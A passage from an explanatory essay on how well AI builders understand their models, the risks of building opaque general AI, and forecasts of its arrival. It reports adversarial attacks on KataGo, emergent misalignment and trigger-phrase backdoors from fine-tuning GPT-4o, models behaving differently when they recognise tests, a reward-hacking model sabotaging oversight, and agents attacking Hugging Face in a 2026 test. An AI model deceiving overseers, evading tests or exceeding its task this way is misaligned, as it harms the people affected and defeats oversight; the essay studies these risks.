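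Generality can still indirectly make a system harder to understand. A model that translates, writes programs and discusses medicine probably needs many more mechanisms than one that only adds, and researchers have to untangle them from each other. It is also uncertain whether people could understand a general system they had written by hand. Such a system might be fairly short if intelligence follows from a few principles, as Yudkowsky hoped in 2007, but if Sutton is right that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, it could have too many parts for anyone to keep track of.

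### Do the builders understand anything important?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that knowing a language model's architecture doesn't begin to reveal what its individual weights do. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that researchers have explained small things, such as why models sometimes rate 9.11 as greater than 9.9, which they attribute to the models treating the numbers as dates. But they say that nobody can answer questions much harder than this, and nobody knows exactly why language models make the chess moves they do.

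Builders do know a model's architecture, training objective and data, and this knowledge explains some important behaviour. For example, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a name it had no reason to recognise. Without the usual chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". Training to predict text rewards plausible guesses, which explains why models make things up. Builders also know that the average loss falls smoothly as models get larger, and regularities like this help them plan the next model.

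Biology is a fair comparison. Lindsey and colleagues observe that evolution's basic principles are simple but the organisms it produces are extremely complicated. A biologist who understood natural selection but had never seen inside an animal would know something important but could not perform surgery. In the Nautilus article, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci suggests that any eventual understanding of these networks may resemble Darwin's *Origin of Species* more than Newton's *Principia*.

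Knowing how a system was trained can lead its builders to guess wrongly about the result. Language models produce one word at a time, so Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to improvise its rhymes at the end of each line. But when Claude was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it started the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Nobody had deduced from the architecture, training objective and data that Claude would plan its rhymes this way. The researchers found such plans in about half the poems they examined.

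Much of the disagreement comes from using "understand" in different senses. Builders know a lot about their method, including the architecture, the training objective, the data and the smooth fall in loss. Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint about the weights is about how the finished system works, and they are mostly right, although it would now be too strong to say that builders understand nothing about this. None of this research amounts to a theory of intelligence, since even the explanation of the addition network covers only addition.

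The kind of understanding builders need depends on what they want to do. A company can train a larger model if it knows the method, but predicting how that model will behave in a new situation requires knowing more about how it works. Even that may not be enough to predict when a new ability will appear. Nanda and colleagues knew how their network did addition and had watched the mechanism form, but they had no general way to predict when a network would suddenly gain an ability.

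## Whether it is dangerous to build what one does not understand

People can't read most of AlphaZero's chess knowledge, but this has hurt no one because the worst the system can do is lose a game. Not understanding a system is dangerous when it can do serious harm and its builders can't predict when it will. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that builders of general AI are in this position, and that the usual ways of making machines safe won't help them.

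### The argument from unforeseen contexts

Engineers make a nuclear reactor safe by imagining what could go wrong inside it, such as a valve or computer failing or the core overheating, and designing it so that none of these events causes a catastrophe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that someone who designs a toaster also imagines what will happen to the bread. The designer knows what the toaster is for, but nothing inside the machine represents that purpose. If you put a cloth in the toaster, it may catch fire, because the designer planned only for bread.

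Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, since anyone who could predict all of them could have played as well as the machine. They could predict only that its moves would tend to lead to a win. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the chess program Stockfish, that we can be sure it will beat any human even though we don't know how.

This unpredictability was harmless for two reasons. Deep Blue could only make legal chess moves, and its programmers had written its goal themselves, based on the rules of the game. A general system might have neither safeguard. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument about such a system goes roughly as follows:

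1. A general system will act in contexts that its designers and users never foresaw. People already do this. They have walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors had to cope with a vacuum.
2. Nobody can list the right behaviour for every context, just as nobody could give a short description of all the things people do to feed themselves.
3. Designers therefore have to specify safe behaviour by its consequences, for example by requiring that the system's actions don't harm people.
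4. A system can meet this requirement only if it predicts the consequences of its own actions, which a toaster can't do.
5. Nobody can check the system's behaviour in every context, so people have to check what it is trying to do.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this would be an awkward position for an engineer. They imagine an aircraft designer who promises that a plane will be very safe but doesn't know whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They can't see what other kind of guarantee is possible for a general intelligence, so they want a way to tell a trustworthy promise from wishful thinking.

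An engineer could read Deep Blue's goal in its code, but nobody writes the goals of a trained system, and interpretability researchers can explain only parts of what a language model does. AI Frontiers illustrates the problem with food. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, which led them to eat energy-rich food. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Someone watching prehistoric people eat would have struggled to tell whether they wanted sweetness or energy, because both led to the same foods. Similarly, a model that behaves well in training could have aims that lead to bad behaviour once it has more options. The comparison shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

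The third step seems too strong. Some rules about behaviour work even in situations nobody foresaw. "Don't operate on patients without their consent", for example, applies to operations nobody has invented yet. Designers can also limit what a system can do, by cutting it off from the internet or requiring a person to approve its purchases. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could reply that the system still has to recognise what counts as consent in a strange case, and that limits make it less useful. These are good replies, but they make the conclusion a matter of degree. The more a system can do without anyone's approval, the more its safety depends on its aims.

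### Alchemists and a submarine

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a 2012 book, Yudkowsky says the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". He tells a story about researchers who trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on photographs it hadn't seen before, but it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers had photographed the tanks in cloudy weather. Yudkowsky admits that the story may not be true, but it illustrates what he calls technical failure, the error of assuming that a system will work in contexts where nobody has tested it. The researchers in the story might have been more careful if they had known that they didn't understand what the network had learned.

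In 2008 Yudkowsky compared people who tried to build AI without understanding it to alchemists. Companies have since built very capable systems, and he and Soares now apply the comparison mainly to safety. Their book's chapter on the companies' safety plans is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to its online resource page. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another page of the supplement, they imagine alchemists in the year 1100 with half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold. Having several plans wouldn't have helped, because none of them could work. They say that in a mature science of AI, experts would know which parts of a system to monitor and what each measurement meant.

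Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is *Titan*, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with sensors meant to warn of damage. After passengers heard a loud bang in July 2022, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull, but nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. *Titan* made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. They conclude that measurements are of little use to people who have no theory for interpreting them.

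The *Titan* disaster supports this conclusion less well than they suggest. They also report that in 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations warned that repeated dives could damage the hull, and refused to authorise crewed tests until someone scanned it for flaws. OceanGate fired him. Other people understood the danger well enough, so the disaster is at least as much an example of a company ignoring its experts and refusing a test.

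The comparison with alchemy has a similar weakness. No chemical reaction can turn lead into gold, but nobody has shown that current methods can't make general AI safe. Alchemists also had recipes that worked, such as those for distilling alcohol and making acids. The comparison fairly describes a field with many recipes and little theory, but we can't infer from it how likely a disaster is. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies in place of evidence. This is a fair criticism of the alchemy comparison, but it is less damaging to the argument from unforeseen contexts, because people can examine each step of that argument without the analogies.

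### Steam engines, drugs and pilots

People have often used things safely before they understood them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of how efficient such engines could be until 1824, and physicists formulated the main laws of thermodynamics around 1850. By then engineers had made the engines much better through trial and error. Much of thermodynamics came from attempts to explain these engines, so waiting for the theory before building them might have greatly delayed the theory too.

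Medicine has similar examples. Companies had sold aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. Doctors already knew a lot about suitable doses and side effects from giving it to many patients. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how they work.

We also trust people whose thinking we can't explain. Nobody can trace how a pilot's brain decides to abandon a landing, so airlines rely on exams, simulators, supervised flights and the pilot's record. If this evidence is good enough for a pilot, it isn't obvious why we should have to explain an AI system's weights before trusting it.

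Yudkowsky's chapter describes engineers as using a rigorous theory to choose a design and then building it. The philosopher Colin Allen replies that engineers modify inherited designs and always go through cycles of testing and refinement. He compares Yudkowsky's general advice about avoiding errors to telling an investor to "buy low, sell high".

These examples show that a theory isn't always necessary for safety. But testing worked here partly because people could learn from their mistakes. After steam boilers exploded and killed many people, engineers built better ones. Another reason is that the tests resembled later use. One patient's body is much like another's, and examiners know a lot about how people who pass flying tests behave afterwards.

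The drug thalidomide shows what can happen when tests leave out an important kind of case. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. About 10,000 children were born with serious defects. Later experiments on pregnant rabbits produced similar defects, although scientists didn't identify the main protein responsible until 2010. Tests on pregnant animals could therefore have prevented the disaster without any understanding of the mechanism, but only if somebody had thought to run them.

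Testing is less reliable for general AI. A system that works in many fields will meet more kinds of cases than testers can think of. It may also recognise a test, as Claude apparently did in some of Anthropic's safety experiments, and behave differently. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows how much of the alarming behaviour in such experiments is role-play, but they think this uncertainty makes it easier for companies to ignore the warnings.

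They also argue that humanity can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. If an AI could kill everyone, this point seems decisive against relying on trial and error with that system. It has less force against learning from weaker systems that can do only limited harm, though some lessons may not carry over to stronger ones.

### What 3,000 clean tests tell us

Suppose a system has passed 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of passing n tests in a row is

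$$(1-p)^n$$

With a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a perfect record less likely. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
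|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero. But 3,000 tests without a failure are compatible with 1,000 failures in a million uses, and a popular chatbot can receive a million requests within an hour. That failure rate may be acceptable for recipes but not for doses of medicine.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests are 30 questions with a hundred wordings each, we may learn little more from them than from 30 tests, which would raise the limit to about 10%.

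The calculation also applies only to the kinds of cases in the tests. Suppose 1% of real uses belong to a kind that the testers left out, and the system fails in half of them. It will then fail 5,000 times in a million uses, even if it is perfect at everything else. Running more tests of the same kinds won't reveal these failures.

Even an accurate failure rate for ordinary use can understate how often a system will fail when someone is trying to make it fail. An opponent who knows how to exploit a weakness that matters in only one ordinary game out of a million may be able to exploit it in every game.

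### A superhuman Go program with a simple weakness

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could see the network's output for any position, but not its weights. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

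An earlier attacker had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. The researchers stopped this by adding a rule about when KataGo could pass. The new attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

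The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo simulated 4,096 continuations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it simulated ten million continuations per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Even amateurs beat the attacker at Go. But a Go expert on the research team learned its strategy by studying its games, and then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. KataGo had been available since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

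KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. This made KataGo much better at resisting the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the improved version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers.

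| Defence | How new attackers did |
|---|---|
| More practice from positions with rings | One won 91% of games with a different trick. Another used a ring to win 56% of games against a later version, even when KataGo simulated 65,536 continuations per move |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then a defender | One won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power |
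| A different type of neural network | Ring attacks still worked |

After the nine rounds, the defender could beat every attacker it had trained against. It still lost to new attackers that used slightly different rings, although people find these no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause. A program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent that exposes its mistakes.

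The study shows that even a narrow system, playing a game with fixed rules and a small board, can meet situations its builders didn't foresee. The researchers found this weakness by training an attacker, so better testing would have found it earlier. But testing and retraining didn't remove it. An explanation of how KataGo decides whether a group of stones is safe might have exposed the mistake and suggested a more general repair. Wang and colleagues found parts of the network that respond differently when a ring is complete, but nobody has shown that a full explanation would solve the problem. Wang and colleagues also think that much more practice against attacks could make KataGo too difficult to exploit.

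### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. It also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

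Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Before publishing, the team asked other AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various possible results, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. Training on the same flawed code didn't make the model broadly malicious when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

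Other researchers have since produced the effect without any code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice misbehaved in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers to prompts outside those subjects.

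The OpenAI researchers think the training strengthens characters the model had already learned from text. A model trained on many stories and arguments can imitate a villain or a sarcastic adviser. Such characters give bad advice, so acting more like one reduces the loss during the extra training, but they also do other bad things. To test this explanation, the researchers split GPT-4o's internal state into features, much as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude. One feature was most active on passages by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the models given the extra training behave better.

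In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Li and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that misbehaviour spreads mainly to prompts that the original model already represents as similar to the bad training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the examples and the malice of the answers was −0.73, so closer prompts usually led to worse answers. They averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be for individual prompts. When they rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content,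 the misbehaviour fell by an average of 52.5%, which is hard to explain if the training simply switches on an evil character.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal state before the extra training could help predict its scores afterwards. These findings help explain the effect, but both studies predict which questions will bring out misbehaviour in models that researchers already expected to misbehave, which is easier than foreseeing the effect in the first place. The two explanations may be partly compatible, since a model could adopt a character more fully in situations that resemble its training.

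Some of the measured misbehaviour may have little to do with bad intentions. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports an experiment in which models were trained on harmless but unusual preferences. When the preferences were about matters such as taste in art, 5.88% of the coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Some studies of malicious training data report rates no higher than this. Rates of 20% or 30% are harder to dismiss this way.

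Better testing would have caught the original problem. If 20% of the answers to suitable questions are malicious, 20 answers have about a 99% chance of including at least one. The testers only had to think of giving questions on other subjects to a model that writes bad code. The damage was also easy to repair. After the OpenAI researchers trained the model on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned.

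In other cases, understanding might do better than testing. Betley's team trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and its broader misbehaviour also depended on the phrase. Testers who didn't know the phrase could easily have missed the misbehaviour. The OpenAI researchers found that the villain feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. This is good evidence that looking inside a model can give an earlier warning, but the researchers knew which feature to watch because earlier tests had revealed the misbehaviour. They don't claim that the method would find a completely unknown problem.

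Companies wouldn't normally train a model on insecure code on purpose. But the OpenAI researchers point out that bad examples could get into the training data through carelessness or sabotage, and that a model could learn to cheat if the program grading its work didn't detect it. In a preliminary experiment, they rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though it didn't become broadly malicious.

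### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in August, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Better isolation of the test could have prevented the harm to Hugging Face even if nobody understood why the agents attacked it, but preventing agents from trying such things is a different problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to find out what "motives" lead to serious misbehaviour and how training and deployment produce them. Testing again whether the agents misbehave would not be enough, because a clean result could mean either that the tendency had gone or that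 the test hadn't triggered it.

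## What this implies for forecasts of general AI

How much time builders have to understand their systems better depends on how soon general AI arrives and whether it arrives gradually or all at once. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that would let them calculate either, but people can ask what sort of theory might be true and what they should expect if it is.

### A forecast from the nature of intelligence

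*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) bases its forecasts on the intelligibility of intelligence. Intelligibility is high if efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles, as in physics, and low if such intelligence has to be a conglomerate of special tricks. McCarthy's talk of Einsteins and Maxwells implies high intelligibility, while Cosmides and Tooby's comparison of the mind to a Swiss army knife implies low intelligibility.

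If intelligibility is high, someone may discover the principles and build human-level AI soon afterwards, with little warning. An AI smarter than people could then apply the same principles to its own design, so growth past the human level might be sudden. People might also understand the design well enough to show that it is safe. If intelligibility is low, we should expect gradual progress with opaque methods, and systems too complicated to prove anything about.

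Part of the evidence comes from brains. If every task needed its own trick, evolution couldn't make an animal cleverer just by adding more of the same brain tissue, much as no simple edit could turn the first half of the Manhattan phone book into the second. But brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. The link is modest. In the 2005 study of people that Salamon and colleagues cite, the correlation was about 0.33, so size accounts for roughly a ninth of the differences in intelligence. Elephants have brains about three times as large as ours, so the arrangement of the tissue must matter too.

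Complex learning also evolved separately in several groups of animals, which Shulman and Bostrom later used in the argument from evolution. Other evidence is mixed. People are very good at seeing and finding their way but bad at long mental arithmetic, which suggests that specialised abilities evolve more easily than general ones. Human communities became more capable through general ideas like the scientific method and through specific ones like potato farming. AI had likewise advanced through general ideas like Pearl's diagrams and through specific techniques like PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by their links. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured high intelligibility, but called this conclusion extremely preliminary.

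Sixteen years later, we can compare their predictions with what happened.

| What to expect if intelligence follows from simple principles | Record from 2010 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| A conceptual breakthrough, not gradual additions of hardware or tricks | Mixed: a few general ideas and a huge increase in computing power |
| Little warning | Mostly wrong so far: years of steadily better models, with jumps on particular tests |
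| If progress comes through neuroscience, brain-inspired AI before copies of whole brains | Hard to judge: nobody has copied a human brain, but recent progress came mainly from outside neuroscience |
| Superhuman AI far better than people at designing AI | Not yet tested |
| Sudden growth past the human level | Not yet tested |
| Designs transparent enough to prove safe | Wrong so far |

Recent progress in AI seems to support low intelligibility only in part. Progress has been fairly gradual and the methods are opaque, as that view would suggest. But the view also implied that engineers would collect special tricks for one domain after another, and instead a single training procedure produced models that are useful in many domains.

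The first prediction also fits badly with the evidence from brains. If larger brains are more intelligent because they contain more of the same structure, then adding hardware to a good design should make it more intelligent. Gradual additions of hardware can therefore follow a breakthrough, though Salamon and colleagues treat the two as alternatives. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most language models, in 2017, and companies then spent years training larger versions of it.

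### A simple procedure with a complicated product

The record is confusing partly because "intelligibility" can refer either to the procedure by which a system learns or to what it has learned. The rule for adjusting a language model's weights fits on one line, but the finished weights are billions of numbers, and researchers can explain only parts of what they do. Sutton draws the same distinction in his second lesson.

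The 2010 predictions depend on different halves of this division. Whether people can read a design and prove it safe depends mostly on the contents. Sudden growth depends more on the procedure, because a better way of learning could improve a system at almost everything. So general AI might arrive suddenly and still be opaque, a combination missing from both original pictures. That combination would be the worst for safety, because builders would have no readable design and little time to study the system.

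A breakthrough is also still possible. The definition concerns *efficient* intelligence, and current training is inefficient by human standards. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by adolescence, while leading models train on trillions. Someone could discover a principle that closes much of this gap, and the discovery would be hard to predict from steady progress with today's methods.

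### Is narrow success a step towards general AI?

Every few years a machine does something that people had thought required general intelligence, and commentators call it a step towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The mistake is to assume that all AI research lies on a single line leading to real AI, so that even a trivial advance seems to bring the goal closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives three examples of systems that people had described as such steps: Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

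The reply is that some first steps do lead to the goal. In 1944 a German V-2 rocket rose about 176 kilometres, less than 0.05 per cent of the distance to the Moon. Wernher von Braun led its development and later that of the rocket that took people there. The V-2 had got little closer to the Moon than a monkey climbing a tree, but unlike tree climbing, rocketry could be improved enough to get there.

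We should therefore ask how much of a narrow system's method would carry over to other tasks. Little of Deep Blue's method would, apart from a general kind of search. AlphaZero's method worked on three games, though only with known rules. GPT-3's method carried over further, as companies trained larger networks in much the same way and got models that could do far more. This was harder to predict. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data would be enough or something more fundamental was missing, and they haven't settled this yet.

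She also warned that people tend to assume a task is as hard for a machine as it is for them, and this warning has held up. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but not one-year-olds at perception and movement. The language models that can't load a dishwasher are a recent example. A machine's performance at advanced mathematics is therefore a poor guide to its performance at housework, and vice versa.

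### What happened to earlier forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, declared in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. A year later Claude Shannon expected something close to a science-fiction robot within ten or fifteen years. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, ask whether anyone could have recognised at the time that such forecasts were mistaken.

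Forecasts of general AI begin with the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference. Its organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, which included using language, forming concepts and self-improvement. The proposal looked trustworthy. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, and another organiser, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. The organisers divided the problem into parts and could point to earlier successes. Computers already did calculations that took highly skilled people, so there was no obvious reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. But Rochester's computer had about 9 kilobytes of memory, and expecting to fit intelligence into a machine like that meant assuming that the brain wastes most of its processing.

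Dreyfus looked much less trustworthy. He was a philosopher without experience in AI, and in 1965 he wrote a combative paper that compared the field to alchemy. Yet he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade, and he identified real obstacles, such as the ambiguity of language and the unconscious processes people use to recognise objects. He went too far when he suggested that digital computers might be near their limit. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his argument that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, a game robots have since played.

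People who followed the usual standards of expertise would have trusted the Dartmouth organisers over Dreyfus, and they would have been wrong. This isn't a reason to trust outsiders in general. Armstrong and colleagues also examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the year they were made. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as those whose dates were still to come.

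One likely reason is that experts learn to judge well when they get quick feedback on many similar cases. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained, but someone predicting AI twenty years ahead gets no such feedback.

Experts can also be too pessimistic. After Kasparov beat Deep Blue's predecessor in February 1996, McDermott told his introductory AI class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players, but they needed fifteen months. He had forecast well before. In 1984 he warned that disappointment might soon cause AI funding to collapse, and about five years later much of it did. But for chess, the trend in programs' ratings was a better guide than his judgement. The ratings had risen for decades, and in 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend and predicted a machine victory by 2000.

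Kurzweil's wider record also supports relying on trends over personal judgement. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess 172 statements he made in 1999 about the world of 2009. The volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true, which is impressive for specific claims made ten years ahead. An assessment that Kurzweil himself commissioned counted 102 of 108 statements as correct.

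Armstrong and colleagues distinguish progress by "grind", which needs only hard work and resources, from progress by insight. People can often predict grind fairly well, but nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because that takes a new idea. If general AI needs a theory first, as Deutsch thinks, its arrival is about as hard to predict as that proof. If training is enough, trends in computing power and performance are much more informative. Anyone who forecasts by extending these trends is therefore assuming that training is enough.

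### Extending a trend

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gave good forecasts for decades although nobody agreed on why it held. Forecasters now extrapolate from measures of what AI can do, also without an agreed explanation for the trends.

One such measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI created it because models eventually score close to 100% on any single test, which then can't be used to tell which of them is better. The index uses the pattern of scores to estimate both how hard each test is and how capable each model is. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

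Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, gives the newest value as 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. This is 24 points above GPT-5, released fifteen months earlier, so the recent rate is about 19 points a year. One unusually good model could account for the difference. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as it adds tests and models, so old scores can change by a few points.

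The other common measure uses time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple way to write the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is 50%. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 32-hour task. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can keep working.

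Globaia puts the longest time horizon at about 17 hours in April 2026, with a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the April figure mainly shows that the best model had become too capable for the test to measure well. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the calculation then lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

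These corrections hardly affect long-range forecasts. The horizon would have to double nearly seven times to grow from 17 hours to a working year, about 2,000 hours. At 129 days per doubling, that would happen around September 2028. A starting value 20% lower delays the date by only six weeks, but if each doubling takes twice as long, the date moves to early 2031. The forecast depends mostly on whether the trend continues, which the measurements can't establish.

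Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated later progress. A theory of why models improve might have helped people predict this change, and could help them predict a slowdown.

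Even a perfect extrapolation of these measures wouldn't give a date for general AI, because no point on either scale marks it. Someone has to judge whether a score of 200 or a horizon of a year would be enough, and the trends provide no basis for that judgement. The tests may also leave out something important. METR's horizon comes mainly from software tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test of whether models improve through repeated attempts at a complex board game, and the results suggest that they struggle to learn from experience. Chollet would regard learning from experience as the most important ability, and a general index could rise for years without that ability improving much.

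### Could AI speed up its own development?

Trends could change again if AI takes over AI research. Each improvement would then help AI find the next one, but discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the help from better AI could outweigh the growing difficulty.

Suppose AI's abilities double in a year. If each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the last, the next takes nine months, the one after that takes less than seven, and in theory an unlimited number fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last, progress slows down even though machines do all the research. Shortages of chips and electricity would limit growth in the first case, but a few quick doublings could still be the sudden growth that Salamon and colleagues had in mind.

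The best recent evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. Globaia reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, mostly by helping human researchers. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models' gains rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

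This is significant evidence, but outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative. When METR included other companies' models, the speedup fell to 1.4 times. The data also fit a one-off jump just as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If the pace stays at double, 2027 will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate, but under one model of the loop it will bring four or five years' worth.

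### Current forecasts

That model belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Their *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described them as backpedaling. By August 2026 their timelines had become slightly shorter, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead. METR then reported a pace of progress that even the most bullish of them had given less than a 4% chance in August. On 10 November, a new update by six forecasters said that all six expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

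Two other forecasts combine many people's views. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has separate questions for "weakly general" AI and the first general AI system, and its July 2026 list shows the crowd's date for each. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which it published in June 2026.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
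|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can do all of an AI company's coding and matches its best people's research judgement | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a fixed set of mostly written tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system, which must also be able to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

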